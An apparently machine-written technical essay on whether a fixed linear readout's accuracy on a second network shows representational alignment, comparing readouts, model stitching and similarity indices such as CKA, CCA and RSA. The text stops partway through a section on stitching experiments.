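# Does higher accuracy through a fixed readout show that two networks' representations have aligned?

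## What a fixed readout measures and what alignment can mean

A neural network turns each input into activations, one list of numbers per layer, and a small classifier can often identify the input's class from one of these lists. To compare networks, researchers sometimes train the classifier on one network's activations and then apply it, unchanged, to another's. Suppose a linear classifier trained on network A picks the right class for 73% of test inputs when applied to network B's activations. Someone then changes B, for example by training it further, and the same classifier now scores 82%. Whether this nine-point gain shows that B's representations have aligned with A's depends on what the classifier's accuracy measures and what "aligned" means.

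*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. Such agreement doesn't show whether either system shares anyone's goals, so "alignment" has a narrower meaning here than in "AI alignment".

### Representations and readouts

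Running $n$ inputs through a layer of network A with $p$ units gives an $n \times p$ matrix of activations $X$, with one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix is the layer's representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, uses the same definition. Let $Y$ be the matching matrix for network B. Most of the comparisons below make sense only if each row of $X$ and the corresponding row of $Y$ come from the same input, such as a picture or sentence.

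A readout is a function that turns a representation into a prediction. The usual kind is linear. It gives an input with activations $x$ the score $xw + b$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ is an offset, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector, and the readout predicts the class with the highest score. A network's own readout is the later layers that turn activations into an answer. A probe is a readout that an investigator trains.

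Probes and a network's own readout can disagree badly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the two in six open-weight language models and the assistant versions made from them by post-training. The task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Laubrock also moved probes between checkpoints (saved versions of one model) to test whether both represent a property in the same way, so researchers do currently infer a shared representation from a working probe.

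A fixed readout keeps the weights that the investigator set on network A, or on B before the change under study. A refitted readout has the same form but gets new weights from B's own activations and labels, so its accuracy shows how readable B is. B's separability is the highest accuracy that any readout of that form could reach on B.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports results for both fixed and refitted probes. One probe learned to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones on the base model Qwen2.5-14B, where its AUC (the probability that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one) was 0.899. The same probe reached 0.926 when applied unchanged to the instruction-tuned version of the model, and a probe refitted on that version reached 0.951.

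A linear score depends only on the component of an input's activations along $w$, so, as Tsatsos notes, movement in any direction perpendicular to $w$ doesn't change the score. In a layer with 5,120 units, B can therefore differ from A in 5,119 independent directions without changing the fixed readout's scores.

Conversely, a trivial difference between representations can lower accuracy a lot. Adding one constant vector $c$ to every row of $Y$ moves every score by the same amount, $cw$, which may be enough to push half of a class across the threshold. This changes the accuracy, but not the inputs' positions relative to one another or the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. So part of a rise in accuracy from 73% to 82% could come from a constant shift in B's activations.

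### What the investigator fits

"The same classifier on another network" can describe several procedures, which differ in how much the investigator fits to network B before measuring accuracy.

| What the investigator fits | Task labels needed? | Is the readout still fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| A rotation of B's activations | No | Yes, behind a fitted map |
| An affine map, by direct matching | No | Yes, behind a fitted map |
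| An affine map, by task loss matching | Yes | In name only, if the readout is linear |
| A new readout | Yes | No |

A fixed readout can be used without any fitting only when the two layers have the same width. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes two image classifiers, one of which encodes a Persian cat as 512 numbers and the other as 2,048. A readout with 512 weights cannot run on the wider network. The units must also correspond, so that unit 7 of B, for example, plays the same role as unit 7 of A. This is plausible when B was produced by training A further, as in Tsatsos's experiments, but there is no reason to expect it when the two networks started from different random weights.

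A fitted map is the usual remedy. It carries B's activations $y$ into A's coordinates, and its general form is affine: $T(y) = yM + c$, a matrix plus a shift. A rotation is the special case where $c$ is zero and $M$ is orthogonal, so that all distances and angles between inputs survive (reflections count too). Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, separate two ways of choosing an affine map. Direct matching makes the mapped activations resemble A's:

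$$\min_T \; \sum_i \lVert T(y_i) - x_i \rVert .$$

Task loss matching uses the correct label $\ell_i$ of each input and makes the final predictions good:

$$\min_T \; \sum_i L\big(h_A(T(y_i)),\, \ell_i\big).$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss and $h_A$ is whatever stays frozen on A's side. If $h_A$ consists of all the remaining layers of A, the procedure is stitching, which joins the early layers of one frozen network to the later layers of another.

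For a linear readout, a line of algebra settles what the labels do. Put the map in front of the readout and multiply out:

$$(yM + c)\,w + b \;=\; y\,(Mw) + (cw + b).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear readout on B, with weights $Mw$. If $M$ is chosen freely using labels, $Mw$ can be any vector, so task loss matching searches the same set of classifiers as training a new readout from scratch, even though $w$ stays frozen. Restricting the map to rotations hardly helps, because a rotation can still turn $w$ to point in any direction. For a linear readout, whether the map was fitted using labels matters much more than how flexible it is. The equivalence fails when several nonlinear layers follow the map, because no affine map can replace those layers.

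"Fixed readout" in the strict sense should therefore mean that the investigator fitted nothing to B. Fitting a map without labels leaves the readout fixed, but the accuracy then depends on both the map and the readout, and a report of it needs to mention both. Even a small preprocessing step counts as fitting if it uses B's own statistics. Tsatsos standardised both models' activations (subtracted each unit's mean and divided by its spread) with the base model's statistics, which keeps the test strict. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, standardised each network by its own statistics before they fitted a rotation. Their overall map is therefore a constrained affine map, which is somewhat more flexible than a rotation alone.

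### Three meanings of "aligned"

In the strictest sense, alignment means *same coordinates*, where $Y$ is close to $X$ entry by entry, so each unit of B responds to each input much as the corresponding unit of A does. An unmapped fixed readout relies on something like this, although it measures only activity along the direction $w$.

In a looser sense, two representations are aligned if they are the same up to a permitted transformation. Klabunde and colleagues formalize this by choosing a group of transformations and calling $X$ and $Y$ equivalent if some member of the group turns one into the other. They list six commonly used groups: reorderings of the units, orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections), uniform rescalings, invertible linear maps, shifts, and affine maps, which include the other five.

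Researchers disagree about which group of transformations to permit. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the case for permitting every invertible linear map $A$, which is that replacing $X$ by $XA$ and the next layer's weights $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the network's output the same. They reject this choice because training by gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and that scale turns out to be similar across networks and useful. They would permit only rotations and uniform rescaling. They accept rotations because, if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, training is as likely to follow a rotated path as the original one. In some settings, even permitting rotations is too much. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings in which each axis runs between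 a pair of opposites, such as "bright" and "dark", so a rotation destroys the meaning of the axes.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) names two points on this scale. Two networks are weakly aligned if they agree up to an affine map, and strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale. The paper's main theorem shows that if two networks agree exactly up to an affine map at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of each unit's nonlinearity at the earlier layer, then the units at that layer must match individually. This brings the two meanings closer together for networks that satisfy the conditions, though two trained networks almost never agree exactly, so the paper also gives approximate versions. Even strong alignment would not make a fixed readout work without a map between the networks, because if two units of B were swapped, each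 of their readout weights would multiply the wrong unit's activation.

In the weakest sense, two representations $X$ and $Y$ are aligned if they carry the *same information about the input*, so that anything one can work out from either, one can work out from the other. Taken literally, this requires very little, because any network that gives different inputs different activations keeps all the information about the input, and an untrained network can do that. The definition becomes useful once one specifies a task and a class of readouts. Two representations are then functionally similar if they support the same predictions on that task with readouts of that class.

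A fixed readout's failure on a second network is poor evidence that the two networks don't share information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a case where a frozen readout did worse on the same network when only the text's formatting changed. In one setting with random networks, frozen linear probes scored 20.6–28.9% on fresh text with numbering and 11.1–12.2% on the same text without it. The paper rightly concludes that a frozen probe's failure to transfer does not show that the representation lacks recoverable information, since a probe trained on the new format might have found it.

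If two representations have the same coordinates, they are also the same up to any permitted transformation. If they are the same up to an invertible transformation, they carry the same information. The converses do not hold in general. Showing that representations A and B support equally good predictions therefore does not show that they share coordinates, but the word "aligned" makes it easy to confuse the two claims.

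There is a second ambiguity, which lies in the tense. "Are aligned" describes a state. "Have aligned" claims a change, and it needs two measurements: for some index of similarity $s$ where higher means more alike,

$$s(A, B_{\text{after}}) > s(A, B_{\text{before}}).$$

An accuracy of 82% alone could at most be evidence about whether A and B are similar now. A claim that their similarity has changed also requires the earlier 73% for comparison. Everything else must stay the same between the two measurements, including network A, the readout, the test inputs, and the rule for fitting a map if there is one.

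Muttenthaler and colleagues make a related distinction among three aims of research in this area: measuring alignment, bridging two representations by projecting them into a shared space, and increasing alignment by updating at least one of the systems. Fitting a map is bridging, and it leaves B's activations unchanged however much the accuracy goes up. "B has aligned with A" means that alignment increased, so B itself must have changed.

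### Four similarity indices

A similarity index compares $X$ and $Y$ with a single number, without using a particular classification task. The transformations an index permits are those that leave its value unchanged. Different indices permit different transformations, so they can lead to different conclusions about which networks are alike, as Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. The formulas below assume that each column has mean zero, which removes constant shifts.

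Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. The numerator looks like a comparison of units, but Kornblith and colleagues show that it equals a comparison of inputs: take the dot product of every pair of inputs in A and the dot product of the same pair in B, multiply the two, and add up over all pairs. CKA is high when inputs that lie close together in A also lie close together in B.

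Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, looks for a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for another such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on, which gives correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ A common summary is their mean square,

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i^2 ,$$

with $p$ the width of the narrower layer. Since the weights are free, any invertible linear map of either representation leaves the result unchanged.

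The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after the best possible rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F = \big( \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_* \big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values, and a distance of zero means a perfect match. In this form the distance still depends on scale, as Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) note in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*. The "shape" version that *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes also removes scale. Some authors, including Balogh and Jelasity, report the squared distance.

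Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, starts from the $n \times n$ matrices $D_X$ and $D_Y$ of dissimilarities between inputs within each network. It lists the entries on one side of the diagonal as a vector $v(\cdot)$ and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(v(D_X),\, v(D_Y)\big).$$

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) treats RSA and linear CKA as closely related, since both compare one network's input-by-input matrix with the other's. RSA's invariances depend on the dissimilarity measure. With Euclidean distance, RSA is invariant to rotation. Many studies instead use one minus the Pearson correlation between two inputs' activations. This version is not invariant to rotation, because Pearson correlation subtracts each input's average over the units, and a rotation generally changes that average. The table in Klabunde and colleagues'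 survey is correct not to list this version as invariant to orthogonal transformations, although Wu and colleagues say it is.

With the two kinds of readout added for comparison, the invariances are as follows.

| Measure | Uniform rescaling of B | Rotation of B | Any invertible linear map of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
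| Procrustes distance | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| RSA, Pearson correlation | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Refitted linear readout, no weight penalty | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Fixed readout, no map | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino call invariance to rotation a fundamental requirement for any similarity measure. An unmapped fixed readout does not meet it.

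Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give a result that explains the pattern. They take a random target, which assigns each input a number, with the numbers uncorrelated and of equal variance. They fit the best linear readout of this target on $X$ and another on $Y$, take the inner product of the two sets of predictions, average over many targets, and normalise. If the fit penalises large weights, the normalised average is exactly linear CKA; if it penalises large outputs, it is the mean squared CCA correlation. So these indices measure agreement between readouts fitted separately to each network, without applying weights fitted on A to B.

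### Rotating a representation

The two tests can disagree even with only four inputs and two units. Suppose network A represents two inputs of the positive class as $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and two of the negative class as $(-2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The readout is the sign of the first coordinate, with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, and it classifies all four inputs correctly.

Suppose B's representation is A's rotated by 90 degrees. The positive inputs now lie at $(-1, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$, and the negative ones at $(-1, -2)$ and $(1, -2)$. The fixed readout still uses the first coordinate, which no longer carries any information about the class, so it gets two of the four inputs right, which is chance. A refitted readout would use the second coordinate and get all four right.

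CKA does not change. For any orthogonal $Q$, setting $Y = XQ$ gives $Y^{\top}X = Q^{\top}X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y = Q^{\top}X^{\top}XQ$. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix does not change the Frobenius norm, so the numerator and denominator both equal $\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$ and their ratio is 1. For these four points, both equal 272. The mean squared CCA correlation is also 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.

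The fall to chance is not gradual. Up to a turn of about 63 degrees the fixed readout still gets everything right, between 63 and 117 degrees it gets half, and beyond that it gets every input wrong. A fixed readout can thus tolerate a fair amount of rotation when the classes are well apart. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17 to 35 degrees in the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts, and the transferred probes' AUC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027 either way. (RSA with Pearson correlation does worse than the readout in the toy case. A turn of 45 degrees takes it from 1 to −0.5, though two units are an extreme setting, since a correlation over two numbers can only be 1 or −1.)

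Something close to the 90-degree case happens with real networks. Maiorca and colleagues trained linear classifiers on several pretrained image encoders and applied each to the other encoders' activations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 0.95 on their own encoder and 0.16 on the others, where guessing would give 0.10. A rotation fitted to paired images, without labels, raised the average on the other encoders to 0.93. The other encoders therefore contained most of the information the classifiers relied on, but in different coordinates.

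A fixed readout can also stay accurate while CKA falls. Stretching the second coordinate of A's four points tenfold, instead of turning the points, puts the positive inputs at $(2, 10)$ and $(2, -10)$ and the negative ones at $(-2, 10)$ and $(-2, -10)$. The readout still classifies all four correctly because the first coordinate is unchanged. CKA drops to 0.28 because the distances between inputs now depend almost entirely on a coordinate unrelated to the class. An unmapped fixed readout tests whether B's activations fall on the correct side of one boundary drawn in A's coordinates, while CKA measures how similarly A and B arrange the inputs relative to one another, whatever coordinates they use.

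## The view that a working readout is alignment enough

A layer's activations affect a network's output only through the layers that come after it. Some researchers conclude that two representations are similar to the extent that later layers can use one in place of the other. On this view, if a readout built for A starts to work better on B, B has become more similar to A in the sense that matters, whatever an index such as CKA shows.

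Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak make the fullest case for the view in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). They suggest appending 1,000 columns of random noise to a representation. CKA between the old and new versions falls, although the new one still contains everything the old one did and a later layer could ignore the noise. Shuffling the positions of the pixels within a layer is an orthogonal transformation, so CKA stays at 1, but it destroys the spatial layout that convolutional layers depend on. In both cases CKA is a bad guide to what the next layer can do with the activations. Accuracy is also easier to interpret. If swapping in another network's layers lowers accuracy by three percentage points, the size of the loss is clear, whereas it is hard to say what a drop in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8 means.

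Holders of this view allow a simple fitted map between the networks, since merely reordering a network's units can make the readout fail without one. Most of their evidence comes from stitching.

### The stitching experiments

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) to find out whether the differences between separately trained networks are real or only apparent. If a representation is invertible, it can always be mapped to any other representation of the same inputs by inverting the first and then applying the second. The existence of a map therefore shows very little unless the map is simple.

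They kept the later layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, and replaced its early layers with those of another network, connecting the two with a bank of linear filters. They tried three other networks, one trained on the same ImageNet pictures, one on photographs of places, and one on both. They fitted the filters with ImageNet labels and froze everything else. AlexNet's own error was 43%, and the hybrids' errors were as follows.

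| Layer at which the networks join | Early layers trained on ImageNet | Trained on places | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without the filters, the error exceeded 99%. With them, the first two layers were nearly interchangeable regardless of the training data, but the fifth layer of the places network was not. Lenc and Vedaldi took this to mean that early layers are generic and later ones are more specific to the task.

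Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test a broader claim, that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. They measured the stitching penalty, the error of the stitched network minus the error of the network that supplied the later layers. For networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, the penalty was at most about three percentage points at any layer. This held for several residual networks of different widths and depths, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. They also stitched networks trained on unlabelled ImageNet images into a network trained with labels, and the penalty stayed within about five points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded three points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

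One worry is that the accuracy may come from the fitted map rather than from aligned representations. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at deep layers, so their map (a linear map applied separately at each position in the image) could not make just any activations useful. When they retrained all the later layers instead of fitting a small map, the test could no longer distinguish a trained network from a random one. The control rules out the crudest version of the worry, but it doesn't measure how much a map contributes when both networks are trained.

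Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric index cannot. Early layers trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network whose later layers had been trained on only 10,000. Early layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the other way round. These results are directly relevant to a fixed readout whose accuracy rises, because the later layers worked better on activations from a network they had not been trained with. Bansal and colleagues interpret those activations as better versions of the same representation.

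Working independently in the same year, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) asked in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* whether one network can do its task with another's representations. They joined pairs of networks that differed only in their initial weights, using two small convolutional designs on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on celebrity faces with 40 labels per picture. They fitted the map so that the stitched network would reproduce the outputs of the network that supplied the later layers. On ResNet-20, one of the small designs, the stitched networks almost matched the originals at most layers, and even the worst join kept 80% of the original accuracy. Wider networks matched better.

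They also stitched a trained network to itself, starting from a map that changed nothing, and then trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and the accuracy hardly changed. Stitched pairs of separately trained residual networks had an average CKA of 0.92. So a network stitched to itself can still work when CKA rates it as less similar to itself than to a separately trained one, although this took deliberate optimisation.

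These experiments used small networks, often trained on the same pictures. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, stitched large vision models trained on different data for different purposes, including DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, and SigLIP2, which learned from pictures with text. When they joined DINOv2's first two layers to the rest of SigLIP2 and fitted the map with task labels, accuracy on a hard classification task was 25.1%, although linear probes on the two complete models reached 46.7% and 53.5%. When they first fitted the map so that the joined network reproduced SigLIP2's final activations, and only then used labels, the same join reached 51.7%. The fitting procedure had caused the poor result. A low stitching score is therefore weak evidence of dissimilarity, because the optimiser may have missed a better map.

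Joining the models near the top gave a higher score than either model's own probe, reaching 71.8% at layer 22 of 24. Because the map here was a small nonlinear network, Mai and colleagues ran a stronger control than an untrained network. They inserted the same trainable map into DINOv2 alone and into SigLIP2 alone. The stitched models beat both controls across the layers tested, so the added capacity doesn't account for the whole gain.

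### What the loss gap measures

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give the view a mathematical form. They start from usable information, which counts only what a stated set of predictors can extract. Let $\mathcal V$ be that set and $\ell$ the correct label. The remaining uncertainty about the label, given B's activations, is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach from them:

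$$H_{\mathcal V}(\ell \mid B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \; \mathbb E\big[-\log f(\ell \mid B)\big],$$

where $f(\ell \mid B)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the correct label. The usable conditional information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when the predictors can have A's activations too:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A \to \ell \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(\ell \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(\ell \mid A, B).$$

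We choose $\mathcal V$ to match a stitching experiment. The set contains A's frozen head $h_A$ applied to A's own activations, and $h_A$ applied to B's activations through any map $T$ from a permitted class. The head's loss on A is $L_A$, and the lowest loss it can reach on B through a permitted map is $L_{B \to A}$.

1. With only B's activations available, the only predictors that can run are the stitched ones, so $H_{\mathcal V}(\ell \mid B) = L_{B \to A}$.
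2. With both available, each predictor in the set still reads either A or B, never both. The lowest loss is therefore the smaller of $L_A$ and $L_{B \to A}$.
3. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A \to \ell \mid B) = \max\big(0,\; L_{B \to A} - L_A\big).$$

So the loss gap of the stitched network *is* the usable conditional information. The result covers a fixed readout with no map as well, since the permitted class can consist of the single map that changes nothing. Suppose the readout's loss is 0.30 on A, and training B lowers its loss on B from 0.80 to 0.50. What A offers this readout beyond B has then fallen from 0.50 to 0.20. This is the most precise sense in which a better score on a fixed readout shows that B has moved towards A. (The result concerns loss, which usually but not always improves when accuracy does.)

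Much depends on step 2, though. No predictor combines the two representations, so the quantity is zero whenever the losses are equal, even if A and B contain different information.

Suppose the pictures show cats, horses, cars and trucks, equally often. For 90% of the pictures, A's activations reveal only whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle. For the other 10%, they reveal only whether it shows something small (a cat or a car) or large (a horse or a truck). B's activations always reveal whichever of these two facts A's do not, and both networks use the same four codes for animal, vehicle, small and large. Each network's activations narrow the picture to two equally likely classes, so A's readout scores 50% on both networks, with the same loss and without a map between them. The usable conditional information is zero in both directions, yet someone with both sets of activations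 could identify the class of every picture.

Almudévar and Ortega also state a version with ordinary mutual information, in which an optimal head and perfect stitching in both directions imply that neither representation adds information about the label to the other. The cats and trucks are a counterexample. In the proof, they show that B leaves no more uncertainty about the label than A does, and conclude that adding A to B could not reduce that uncertainty, which doesn't follow. The converse does hold. If B already contains everything A has about the label, a flexible enough map will let A's head use it.

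### Two directions, and fine or coarse tasks

Running A's readout on B tests only whether B can supply what that readout needs. B may also contain a great deal that A lacks. For example, a network computes each layer from the one before it, so a map from the earlier layer to the later one exists, but the later layer may have discarded information that no map can restore. Almudévar and Ortega therefore test both directions. In each, they divide the stitched accuracy by the head's accuracy on its own network, and they use the smaller ratio as the score. Over 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, the two directions often agreed but differed widely in many pairs. Testing a claim that A and B have aligned would therefore also involve running B's readout on A, before and after the change.

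The choice of task matters as much as the direction. One task is coarser than another if its labels follow from the other's, as "animal" follows from "cat". If A can add nothing to B about the finer label, it can therefore add nothing about the coarser one. The reverse does not hold, since two networks may both separate animals from vehicles perfectly when only one of them can tell a cat from a horse. The finest task is reconstructing the input itself, and similarity on that task implies similarity on every task whose labels depend only on the input.

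To check this, Almudévar and Ortega used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They froze the trained networks and gave each a new linear head for the 20 groups. Similarity on the groups was almost always at least as high as on the classes, and they attributed the few exceptions to optimisation noise.

Real exceptions to the rule are also possible, because it covers equal loss as well as shared information, and it is false for equal loss. In the example with cats and trucks, A and B score the same on the four classes, but A gets 95% at telling animals from vehicles and B gets 55%. The CIFAR-100 results suggest that trained networks rarely behave like this. Even so, a fixed readout with two classes, like the probe for unsafe prompts that Tsatsos moved between language models, tests only a coarse distinction, so its success implies little about finer ones.

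### From similar activations to a working readout, and back

If A's and B's activations are close up to a linear map, the later layers of A ought to work on B. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, turn this into a bound. Let $R_A$ be A's own squared error on the task and $R_{B\to A}$ the squared error after stitching with the best linear map. Let $e$ be the mean squared error that remains when a linear map predicts A's activations from B's, and suppose that A's later layers never stretch a distance by more than a factor $\kappa$. Their bound, slightly rearranged, is

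$$R_{B \to A} \;\le\; \big(\sqrt{R_A} + \kappa \sqrt{e}\,\big)^2 .$$

With $R_A = 0.04$, $e = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 1$, the stitched error is at most 0.09. With $\kappa = 10$ the limit is 1.44, which may be too high to rule out any error. Insulla and colleagues express $e$ through kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. Although $e$ is not CKA itself, it is zero when CKA on centred activations is 1.

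The bound shows that similar activations lead to a working readout, but the converse need not hold. It fails even in the small example used earlier to compare CKA with a readout, where A places its four inputs at $(\pm 2, \pm 1)$ and the class depends only on the first coordinate. If B records only the first coordinate, a linear map from B's activations lets A's readout classify every input correctly, but those activations carry no information about A's second coordinate. In trained networks, Almudévar and Ortega found that stitching nearly always preserved at least 95% of the accuracy when one layer could reconstruct another almost perfectly, but it often did equally well when the reconstruction was poor.

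Under two further conditions, a working readout does imply that the mapped activations are close to A's. A's later layers must never shrink a distance by more than some fixed factor, and the stitched network must closely reproduce A's outputs, not just the right labels. Any large difference between the activations would then still show in the outputs. Classifiers fail the first condition because they are built to discard information, so their later layers shrink some distances to zero.

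### Why hard tasks might force alignment

Contravariance theory offers a way around this. According to the theory, the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so any two solutions must resemble each other. If this is right, success on a hard task is evidence about the representations themselves.

The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi described earlier, in which affine alignment at two adjacent layers forces individual units to match, relies on kinks in the units' responses. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its response has a kink at zero. If the next layer uses the unit, the kink appears in that layer's activations too. An invertible affine map can't remove or create a kink, so if the two networks' next layers are affinely related, B must have a unit whose kink falls on the same inputs.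 The share of units that match is at least the number the task requires divided by the width of the layer. If any network with the same loss must use 384 units in a layer of 512, at least 75% of them match.

A second theorem removes the need to assume alignment at every layer. If the final layers of A and B agree up to an affine map, the units match one layer earlier, and the same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The theorem requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit is redundant. It also excludes certain special settings of the weights, which would have probability zero if weights were spread evenly over all possible values. Training doesn't spread them evenly, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours the special settings.

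For networks whose final layers agree only approximately, the theorem also requires that no layer flattens any direction completely, and the permitted error can grow with each layer. If each layer doubled the error, the squared error in the bound would be 1,024 times larger after five layers. Nobody has yet calculated these growth factors for real architectures. Nobody has measured minimality either, though Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably use much of their width, since making them larger still improves their predictions. In transformers, the residual stream (the running sum of activations that passes from block to block) aligns only up to an affine map, and investigators usually probe language models there.

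Proponents of this view conclude that for hard enough tasks the choice of similarity measure hardly matters, because performance alone forces units to match. The theorems support a narrower claim, because zippering requires final activations that are affinely related on every input, and high accuracy doesn't establish that. Two classifiers can label every picture correctly even if their scores for the other labels are not affinely related. A fixed readout that scores 82% is even further from meeting the condition. The theory does give a reason to put more weight on a readout with many classes than on one with two.

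### What the view concedes

People who hold this view accept that whether two networks count as aligned depends on the task. Bansal and colleagues describe this as the downside of ignoring features that a task doesn't need. They add that networks in their experiments learned similar early layers for quite different tasks. For instance, the first half of a network trained only to tell objects from animals worked as well in a ten-class network as that network's own early layers.

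Whether two representations count as aligned also depends on the class of maps allowed between them. As noted earlier, using labels to fit an unconstrained linear map in front of a linear readout amounts to refitting the readout, which Insulla and colleagues prove for squared error. Positive results from stitching therefore don't automatically carry over to linear probes. Almudévar and Ortega regard the need to choose a class of maps as a freedom, and reject the idea that one similarity measure could serve all purposes.

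On this view, a rise in accuracy from 73% to 82% with no map means that A's readout can use B's representations better, on that task and in that direction. Critics can accept this. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, call what standard stitching measures "forward compatibility", and object that networks can have it even when they rely on different cues in the input.

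## The view that unlike representations can pass the same test

Two networks might sort birds into the same ten species equally well, one by shape and the other by plumage. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, call two representations similar only if they capture the same patterns in the input, so they would call these two networks' representations different. Networks trained by gradient descent often rely on shortcuts, which are simple cues that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. If a readout works equally well on a network that relies on a shortcut and on one that doesn't, an investigator can't tell from the readout's accuracy which network relies on the shortcut.

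### Colour patches in a digit classifier

To know which cue each network used, Smith and colleagues coloured the backgrounds of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One network had to name the digit while the background colour varied at random, so it had to learn shape. Another had to name the colour while the digit varied at random. A third trained on plain patches of colour with no digit in them.

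They then stitched the early layers of each network to the later layers of the shape-trained one. They fitted and tested the map between the layers on pictures in which colour and digit always agreed (for example, every 0 was on red and every 1 on green). The shape-trained network alone scored 97.8% on these pictures. The stitched networks with early layers from the colour-trained or patch-trained network scored 99.9% when the join came before the first block of layers.

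In this experiment, a network trained to name colours may still pass shape information through its early layers, and the map could use it. So Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They joined the patch-trained network to a network trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, and fitted and tested the map on colour patches alone, so the activations could not contain any digit shapes. Accuracy was 100% at every layer where they joined the networks, against 99.0% for the greyscale network on its own digits. The usual rule counts two networks as compatible if the stitched network does as well as the network that supplied its later layers. By that rule, these two were fully compatible.

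The results also undermine Bansal and colleagues' proposal that a gain in accuracy reveals a better representation. Early layers from the patch-trained network raised the shape-trained network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and early layers from the shape-trained network raised the patch-trained network's from 68.6% to 98.5%. If gains measured quality, each representation would be better than the other. Even stitching the shape-trained network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%. The map probably let background colour influence the answer, since colour always matched the label in the pictures used to fit the map.

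### Separated clusters are often enough

Smith and colleagues next replaced the early network's activations with artificial points. They drew one random vector per class, scattered thousands of points around each, and fed the points through a fitted map into the later layers of a trained network. This worked with the shape-trained digit network, so they tried it with a larger network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

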